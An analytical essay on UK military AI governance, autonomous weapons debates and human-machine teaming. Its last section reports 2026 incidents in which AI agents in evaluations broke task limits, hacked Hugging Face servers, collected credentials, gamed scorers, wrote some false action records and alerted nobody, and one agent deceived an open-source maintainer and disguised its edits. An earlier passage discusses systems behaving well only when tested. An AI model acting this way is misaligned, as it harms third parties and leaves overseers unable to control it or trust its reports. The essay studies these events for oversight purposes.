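The approval process is less well suited to a system whose mistakes its operators cannot recognise. If such a system does better in trials, it looks less likely to cause harm, so its risk rating may fall and less senior people may approve it. Yet it needs more scrutiny than its average score suggests, and the rating does not separately record whether anyone in the department could tell when the system was wrong.

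JSP 936 recommends that where AI supports risky decisions, an expert should check its output. This works while the expert is the better judge. Suppose the system is right 98 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and the expert 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the system will be right in about 84 per cent of cases, so an expert who always overruled it would make the results worse. The expert might still help by explaining a particular disagreement, for example by pointing out that the map is out of date, but that takes longer than a check.

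The Ministry also lets teams argue that an AI is acceptable if its risk is no greater than that of the human decision it replaces. This is a fair starting point, but every copy of a program makes the same mistakes, whereas people's mistakes vary. If the software identifies one model of ambulance as a launcher, every drone in the brigade will do so on the same day, and the problem would not be apparent from an average error rate of one in 200.

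### Good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test

Most of the evidence that JSP 936 requires comes from trials, so it is reliable only to the extent that trials resemble use. The two can differ in mundane ways. If every launcher on the range stood near white safety posts, a drone trained to find launchers may have learned to detect the posts instead. The Ministry warns that AI can rely on features of the data that a person would not, and wants the data used for checking to be collected separately where possible. Checkers who took their pictures away from the range would probably find the fault.

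A more capable system could cause a worse problem by behaving differently when there are signs that it is being tested, even if nobody intended this. If testers penalise bad behaviour, training will favour a system that avoids it where testers are looking. The system would then pass every step in the imagined approval, and more runs on the same range would add confidence without adding information. JSP 936 covers large language models as well as target recognition, so this possibility is within its scope, but none of its requirements specifically addresses it. The closest is a rule for learned behaviour, which requires the team to show that the training method and data meet the intent of the requirement. This could prompt a careful team to look for unintended aims, but a hurried team could satisfy the rule with a good score alone.

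Monitoring in service should eventually reveal the difference, possibly within weeks for software that a headquarters uses every day. A weapon is harder to monitor because in peacetime all the drone's recorded flights would be exercises, with no attacks on real launchers. The Ministry could set aside some of the battlefield data it gets from Ukraine, feed it to the drone's software with nothing to mark it as a trial, and compare the targets it chooses with those it chose on the range.

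## The dispute with campaigners over autonomous weapons

In its second mode, the launcher-hunting drone from the imagined approval process picks a target and attacks it without an officer's confirmation. Most people in the international debate would call it an autonomous weapon. For years the Ministry of Defence would not have, because its definition excluded every weapon that anyone could then build, including this drone. Campaigners attacked the definition, and the argument is now about the language of teams and suitable human involvement that the Ministry has since adopted in its place.

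### What the Ministry meant by "autonomous"

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do, and some use no AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The weapon relies on its sensors and a stored description of what to hit, so the person may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

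The Ministry's test was what the machine understood. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, quotes its doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, which defined fully autonomous weapons, much as JCN 1/18 defines autonomous systems, as machines "with the ability to understand higher-level intent". The two tests give different answers for most weapons:

| Weapon | Selects and attacks targets by itself | Understands higher-level intent |
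|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes, crudely | No |
| Phalanx, a ship's radar-controlled gun that shoots down missiles | Yes, in automatic mode | No |
| The launcher-hunting drone | Yes, in its second mode | No |
| A machine that grasps a commander's purpose and plans its own attack | Yes | Yes |

Only the machine in the last row counted as autonomous for the Ministry, which did not expect anyone to build one in the foreseeable future. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of weapons, called this definition "narrow and futuristic" in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. The group objected mainly to the Ministry's accompanying promise that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Under the Ministry's definition, the promise ruled out nothing that a manufacturer could offer, and the Ministry accepted that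 Phalanx was "very highly automated". According to War on the Rocks, a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. That drone would probably not have counted as autonomous under the old British definition.

The Ministry had some reason to avoid the usual definition, which covers defences that navies have relied on for decades, but it could have adopted that definition and argued for an exception for ships' defences. Watts observes that people tend to define these terms to suit their own interests, and this applies to campaigners as well as ministries. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI asked the Ministry to align its definition with the one used in the rest of the world. Ministers, including Mark Lancaster, refused. In November 2021 Lancaster, by then a member of the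 Lords, asked whether the government had agreed not to develop autonomous weapons.

The old definition looks less futuristic in 2026. General-purpose AI models can work out the steps needed to carry out a broad instruction, and an American uncrewed jet has turned a pilot's broad commands into manoeuvres. Whether such software "understands" intent is debatable, but a weapon built around it could arguably meet the definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* records that the Ministry has since withdrawn that doctrine, so the definition no longer applies, although real weapons are beginning to approach it.

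### Article 36's reading of JCN 1/18

In JCN 1/18 the Ministry kept the old definition in the glossary, but in an annex it described autonomy as a matter of degree that varies by function. Article 36 responded within two months with *Shifting definitions* (2018), which welcomed the annex as a sign of "flexibility" and credited much of this to pressure from campaigners and members of parliament. The paper called the change subtle because the Ministry had neither rejected nor replaced the old definition.

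Article 36 wanted the Ministry to describe the control that people must keep over choosing targets and applying force, "in particular places and at particular points in time", but did not ask for a new definition straight away. It also asked Britain to support negotiations on a treaty and to involve other government departments.

Treating autonomy as a matter of degree makes that description easier to write because it separates the decisions. With Phalanx, for example, a person decides when to switch the gun on, and the gun selects which track to shoot at. But a sliding scale doesn't set a point at which a weapon becomes unacceptable. If people control nine of a drone's ten functions and the drone chooses whom to attack, they control most of its functions but not the one that matters most. The Ministry wrote of balancing AI against human control according to risk and efficiency, while Article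 36 was asking how little human control could be allowed.

The Ministry moved partway towards the campaigners' position. Its 2022 policy covers weapons that "identify, select and attack targets", which is close to the campaigners' definition. That September a minister, Baroness Goldie, told a peer that officials were still working out what context-appropriate human involvement meant, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). She added that military lawyers at DCDC review whether new weapons are lawful. DCDC also wrote the case for teaming.

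The promise remained in place, but it now refers to "fully autonomous" weapons. In June 2023 Theresa Villiers, a former Conservative cabinet minister, asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. Anews' *UK minister* (2023) reports that he did not agree, but repeated the promise and the 2022 standard and said that Britain did not rule out AI in weapons. The government no longer has an official definition of fully autonomous weapons, so the promise is as hard to break as it was under the earlier definition, which no weapon could meet.

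### How much the human member of a team does

The word "team", like the phrase "in the loop", doesn't specify how much the person does. Drone Wars UK makes the strongest complaint about this, although it objects to AI targeting in general, not to teaming specifically. In its article on ASGARD, it argues that faster targeting decisions significantly erode human oversight and accountability. Its *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* goes further, saying that more civilian casualties will inevitably follow.

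The contracts give some support to the complaint about oversight. According to Computer Weekly, the 26 companies will work on the "Decide" part of a cycle of sensing, deciding and striking. DCDC had expected people to keep making the decisions in ambiguous situations. The Ministry says that the software supports decisions and that the Ministry's standard of human involvement still applies. This settles who has the authority to decide, but not how much that person contributes to the decision.

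The claim about casualties depends on error rates. If one strike in 200 hits the wrong target, a corps that attacks 24 targets a day makes such a mistake about once every eight days, and one that attacks 240 a day makes more than one a day. To make no more mistakes than the slower corps, the faster one would have to cut its error rate to one in 2,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 6,000 trials without an error. Better software might achieve that, but more casualties are likely if the Army gets faster without becoming much more accurate.

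In *Autonomous military targeting* (November 2026), Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that studies the effects of explosive weapons, criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. His criticism is useful whatever one thinks of AI, because both the Ministry and its critics would need good records of civilian deaths to check whether its systems had made strikes safer.

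### Delegation described as partnership

Partners in a team can usually object to each other's plans. A weapon that attacks anything matching a stored description can't object to its orders, and the officer can't overrule it once its link fails. Calling the two a team makes it harder to see when the officer handed over the decision. Article 36 comes closest to making this objection to teaming itself. It approves of the annex in its 2018 paper, but also asks how far people can "delegate life or death decisions to AI functions".

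The Ministry can fairly reply that JCN 1/18's model for working with machines is mission command, which is openly a way of delegating. Armies also call a sergeant and a private a team without suggesting that they are equals. The objection is stronger against looser uses of "team", such as DASA's call for agents that were "equal not subservient" to a warship's crew.

Some critics hold that people should not delegate certain decisions to machines at all. A witness told the Lords committee that handing over life-and-death decisions threatens human dignity, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness also saw a conflict with the Martens clause, a law-of-war provision protecting people under "principles of humanity" where no treaty covers their case. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in November 2026 that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a human being lives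 or dies, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*.

In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence countered that some highly automated weapons might eventually follow the law of armed conflict better than people do, and that a state might then find it hard to justify not using them. Better machines would strengthen this argument but would not answer the objection about dignity, which concerns who decides to kill and would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. The dignity objection has much less force when the target is an incoming missile. Article 36 therefore regards a ban on autonomous weapons that target people as critical, and such a ban would not affect Phalanx's use against missiles.

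### Where responsibility ends up

Overton (2026) argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. In 2025 he told the Morning Star that digital targeting webs erase "crucial lines of accountability". His criticism is of military AI as a whole, but it also applies to human-machine teams. If a company trains the software, a staff officer sets its filters and an operator presses the key, all three contribute to a bad strike. Investigators will find the operator's contribution most easily because it is recorded with a name and a time.

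Officials usually reply that responsibility always stays with people. In November 2021 Goldie told the Lords that human responsibility for using a system "cannot be removed, irrespective of the level of autonomy", as Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons* reports. According to UK Parliament, one witness to the later Lords inquiry called a similar principle "an excellent starting point", since machines cannot bear responsibility, but doubted whether Britain's position amounted to a policy.

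The principle prevents anyone from blaming the machine, but it does not show which person is to blame, and it can make the operator's position worse. As machines take over more decisions, the same people remain responsible for results they did less to choose. In JCN 1/18 the Ministry asked for "meaningful human accountability", while campaigners ask for meaningful human control. The American officer whom an Army board blamed for the loss of the F-18 in 2003, for example, was accountable for the missile but had very little control over it. The Ministry's later principles partly close this gap by requiring that the responsible people have defined means of control. After an accident, campaigners could test whether these principles work by checking if the inquiry examined the people who accepted the system as closely as the person who used it.

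Outsiders' access to such questions is now less certain. Richard Moyes, the Article 36 director, sat on the AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) list him alongside the head of DIEM Analytics, which supplied agents for Intelligent Ship, so the panel included both a critic and a contractor. Drone Wars UK reports that the Ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and complains that the change favours experts over ethics. The new name alone proves little. The group's value as a check will depend on whether it includes people like Moyes and publishes its minutes. Drone Wars UK also reports that ministers have exempted Taskforce RAID from "standard financial and procedural controls". The exemption matters little if it only speeds up purchasing, but it is serious if it extends to the ethical approvals in JSP 936.

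### The Lords report of 2023

The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It concluded that the government had not met its aim of being "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, to keep meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life, and to lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command and control. It also called for better parliamentary oversight and more effort to win public support.

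According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, the government called the committee's report "thought-provoking" and said that its call for caution already "mirrors the MoD's approach to AI adoption". The government's priority was to maximise military capability against adversaries who "are unlikely to be as responsible". It declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and repeated that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons.

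Besides officials' doubts that any definition would last, the government may have a simpler reason for refusing to adopt one. The usual definition would include ships' defences such as Phalanx, so ministers would have to withdraw their promise or write exceptions into it. The exceptions would be useful, because each would have to describe a kind of weapon, a kind of target and the human control that made it acceptable, which is much of the legal minimum that Article 36 wants.

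JCN 1/18 makes the same objection as ministers to setting limits early, and also warns that others might misuse such laws. The objection was stronger in 2018, when the weapons were mostly hypothetical, than it is now.

The debate usually concerns armed conflict, but a witness pointed out that the state also uses force in policing. The Ministry's standard for human involvement applies to defence, so it would not cover a police force that bought an armed drone. Article 36 had made a related point in 2018 when it asked for a cross-government position on human control of AI.

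### Britain in the UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Campaigners want Britain to work in other forums too. According to Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, Moyes's only recommendation to the inquiry was that Britain join a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Britain has voted for such a resolution, but ministers prefer the CCW. In Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty described the CCW as inclusive, expert and consensus-based.

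| Date | Occasion | What Britain did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A question in the Lords on whether it supported a treaty | Cited the CCW's existing mandate to draft "elements" of an instrument |
| November 2024 | General Assembly committee vote on autonomous weapons | Voted in favour, with 161 other states |
| May 2025 | UN discussions in New York | Helped lead a statement calling the CCW the best opportunity for progress |
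| September 2025 | Statement by 42 states that the draft was ready for negotiation | Did not join |
| November 2026 | CCW review conference | Joined the consensus on a two-year process |

In October 2024 Lord Coaker, by then a minister, answered the question about a treaty by describing the mandate, as Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2024) records. Three years earlier, in opposition, he had pressed Goldie to say "unequivocally" that people would always be involved in lethal decisions.

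Article 36 argues in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain's conduct does not match its rhetoric. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the UN in 2024 that armies were using AI "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. A year later, Britain did not join a statement that France, Germany and 12 other NATO members supported. Article 36 also claims that the statement of May 2025 was meant to shut down discussion in New York. The record supports the charge of passivity fairly well, since Britain accepts what everyone else accepts and has not pressed for negotiations. The motive behind the May statement is harder to establish. In its *Working paper* (2025), the UK government praised the draft as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations" and did not mention negotiating.

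The best argument for the CCW is that it includes the United States and Russia, two of the countries a treaty most needs to bind. But Britain evidently thinks a treaty can be worth having without them, since in the same paper the government urges other states to join the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Both were negotiated outside the CCW, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined them.

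By September 2026, when the CCW's expert group finished its draft, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with the law. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, the text lost its references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it now covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. Britain already requires its own military AI to be reliable and expects the people responsible to understand it, so it could support restoring several of these terms without tightening its own rules.

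In October the General Assembly voted 163 to five for negotiations, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The CCW review conference in Geneva the following month stopped short of negotiations. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Article 36 had predicted in 2025 that Russia, the United States or others might veto negotiations or insist on something weaker than a legal instrument, and the latter is still possible.

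Britain has shifted its position slightly. It used to hold that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, but it has now joined a process that, UA.News reports, will consider whether states need to codify or develop that law. Luke Pollard, who announced the decision, also stressed the military benefits of autonomous weapons, such as reducing the risk to troops and operating where an enemy denies access.

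The expert group also dropped its references to the design and development of weapons. A rule that covers only use could require the officer who launches a drone to exercise judgement over the place, time and type of target. It would not cover the months of training in which the drone learned what to look for, so an officer could follow the rule exactly with a drone that had learned to look for the wrong things.

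## AI agents that left their assigned task in 2026, and whether a team needs shared goals

A drone that has learned to look for the wrong things is a problem for the idea of a team as well as for the law. People usually expect team members to want roughly the same result. If a team requires that, a machine with a different aim can't be a member, however well it flies. If it doesn't, it is less clear how a "teammate" differs from a "tool".

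### What the members of a team owe one another

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, worked out four conditions from the way people coordinate, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory:

- **A basic compact:** the members agree, often tacitly, to work together. Each sometimes puts its own short-term aims aside for the team's, and tells the others if it is dropping out.
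- **Mutual predictability:** each member can anticipate the others well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- **Common ground:** the members share the relevant facts and assumptions, and repair any mismatch they notice.

During an army exercise, a brigade commander telephoned a member of his staff to ask whether he had seen a change on their shared display. The display could not show whether the staff member had seen it, so the commander had to restore the common ground himself.

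The compact requires only "some degree of goal alignment". Drivers on a motorway are going to different places, and each mainly wants to arrive safely, but they coordinate by following the same rules. A driver rushing someone to hospital may break the rules, but switches on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. By this standard, a team can include members with different aims, but not one that silently abandons the agreement.

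In 2004 Klein and his co-authors thought that no machine, existing or expected soon, could fully enter into such a compact, but that some might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice does. They also noted that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable.

### Teammate or tool

People trust human teammates partly because they assume those teammates understand the situation much as they do and have a self that cares about letting them down. A robot has no such understanding or self, so even a skilled robot may prove untrustworthy, and people may refuse to accept it as a teammate.

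Getting people to accept a machine as a teammate seems to be the easier part of human-machine teaming. In an experiment with 56 people, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996, *Can computers be teammates?*) found that participants who believed they and a computer depended on each other came to see it as part of their team. Computers of that period plainly had no commitment to anyone, so feeling part of a team with a machine is poor evidence that it meets any of the four conditions.

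SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports that Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, sees three dangers in treating robots as teammates: people misuse them out of attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and misjudge what they are suitable for. Military vocabulary especially encourages the second mistake. A pilot who calls an uncrewed jet a "wingman" may expect it to object to a bad plan, as a human wingman would.

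Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, would drop the team metaphor. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), he says the familiar picture of a human shaking hands with a robot is misguided. He wants "greater human control of ever-increasing automation" and displays that help people ask better questions. He prefers the word "tele-bots" for machines that people control.

Defenders of teaming can reply that "team" is a metaphor for designers and does not require the machine to have goals. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) asks that users be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. An autopilot could meet both requirements without wanting anything. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists function allocation and adjustable autonomy among the ways to make cooperation more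 team-like, and engineers can test either without settling whether the machine has goals. Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the choice between tool and teammate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead.

This is a good reply for a machine such as Patriot, whose software could misclassify an aircraft but could not disable the crew's controls or alter their display to hide the mistake. The reply is weaker for software that chooses its own methods over many steps, because what people can see and redirect may then depend on the software's goals.

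### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could break into software. These agents were general-purpose models that could run programs and work towards a result for days. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by using one specified flaw. The instructions ruled out other routes. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

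On 11 July some of the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data and a range of credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face cut them off two days later. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them free computing but no payment and could remove non-public information from the report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message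 board the agents had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

An early report in Fortune (2026) said the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account concluded that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that many agents had already worked out their flag by a forbidden shortcut. They had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they went looking for information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour,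 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got the flag, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Going by what they wrote in their reasoning and then did, many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did.

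The participation figures are fairly reliable because the investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. The figures on motives are less reliable because the transcripts were too long for people to read, and the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

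OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to the tasks and partly to training. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that explanation is OpenAI's own.

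### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a smaller incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber security exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

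Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Scientific American reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

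The agents were trying to complete the exercise. Some prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible within the rules, but AISI notes that in some runs an agent misbehaved although it had everything it needed for a legitimate solution. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. This assumption is close to Robert's false expectation of responsibility, though the testers were professionals who were not treating the agents as colleagues. AISI also could not establish when the agent thought its targets were real and when it thought they were part of a fictional test.

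### Which conditions failed

| Condition | OpenAI's agents | AISI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic compact | Broke the limits of the task and alerted nobody | Left the exercise, and one disguised what it had done |
| Predictability | Staff saw early signs in May, but the implications were not understood | Went further than AISI had anticipated |
| Directability | Staff could stop the runs, but connected them to the attack only nine days after it began | Staff stopped every run within an hour of an alert, about three days after the behaviour began |
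| Common ground | Agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |

These incidents show how such agents behave when they get stuck, which a prospective teammate needs to know. They are not examples of a human-machine team failing, because neither group of agents was in a team with its testers.

The failures of common ground were the most ordinary. Better prompts and clearly stated scoring rules would have corrected them and might have prevented much of the trouble. The agents were still partly directable, since staff in both places could shut them down, but this was of little use until someone knew there was a reason to. A pilot has the same difficulty in deciding when to recall an uncrewed jet.

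The failure of the compact was more serious. Many agents knew the limits and crossed them, and unlike the driver with the hazard lights, they gave no warning. Yet OpenAI's agents came close to meeting all four conditions among themselves. They assigned jobs, asked one another to hold or veto risky actions, and adopted signatures to prevent impersonation. Some ran experiments to give the others information even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks, which is almost exactly the sacrifice that Klein's compact requires. The cooperation was patchy, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. But agents can work well as a team in this sense while working against the people in charge, and an agent can transfer its compact from those people to its peers.

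The agents' goals diverged from OpenAI's in two ways. Most agents were still trying to pass the test, as OpenAI had asked, but OpenAI wanted to learn what they could do within its rules. An agent that passes by tampering with the scoring defeats that purpose. Other agents drifted further and began to collect access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

A team probably does not need identical goals, but each member has to accept the limits that the others set on its methods and report when it cannot work within them. The design-metaphor reply overlooks this requirement because it treats the ability to see and redirect a machine as a property of the display and controls. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of actions that agents had taken. Those it found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. Even so, what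 investigators could see depended partly on the agents.

Developers could restore the team metaphor by training agents that reliably accept limits, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Alternatively, engineers can put the record and the limits where the agent cannot reach them. Klein and colleagues recommended this second approach in 2004, when they proposed policies that regulate a system's behaviour without needing its cooperation. Shneiderman could fairly say that this makes the machine a well-controlled tool again. Calling it a tool would not have helped by itself, because OpenAI's staff had also meant to keep control.

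### How much carries over to military systems

Most British military systems with any autonomy have one job and few ways of doing it. StormShroud's jammer or a warship's route planner could pursue a badly chosen aim, but neither could search for another organisation's servers. The July agents had general skills, ran for long periods and, in OpenAI's case, operated as tens of thousands of copies at once.

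The tests also encouraged this behaviour. An agent ordered to break into one system can easily go on to break into another, whereas a program that plans supply routes has less reason to try. Both organisations had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thinks the filters OpenAI had switched off for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not assess this. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, but this is not an estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because AISI's runs were all attempts at much the same exercise and some agents built on what earlier ones had left.

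These differences make a similar incident in a British headquarters unlikely today, but the armed forces could remove several of them. A filter that blocks cyber attacks would also block the lawful work of a military cyber unit, which would have reason to ask for a model without it. War produces many tasks that nobody can complete as ordered, for example because the target has gone. Military networks are often separate from the internet, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to be too, and they got out through a shared service they needed for ordinary work.

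The number of agents also matters, because an officer with 50 agents, like the operator of a drone swarm, would mostly see their results. That officer would be in a position more like that of OpenAI's staff than an officer who works with one agent would be.

### What British defence has published on the problem

AISI is part of a civilian department, not the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry's 2025 note on command and control proposes AI agents for headquarters, but public sources do not show whether British forces have given any general-purpose agent as much freedom to act as the agents had in July.

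Neither Dstl nor the Ministry appears to have published research specifically on goal divergence. The closest passage in doctrine is the 2018 concept note's paragraph on emergent effects. It fits the Hugging Face incident, in which agents drew one another in, much better than it fits the AISI case, in which a single agent acted deceptively. The monitoring that Dstl's scientists recommend and Dstl's trials with medics might not reveal what a system does when its task turns out to be impossible.

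AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to leave its boundaries alone. A British project team could act on that under the existing rules by showing that the system cannot alter its own limits. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. A planning aid that answers "this cannot be done within the rules" has kept to the agreement, so testers should include some impossible tasks and count that answer as a success.
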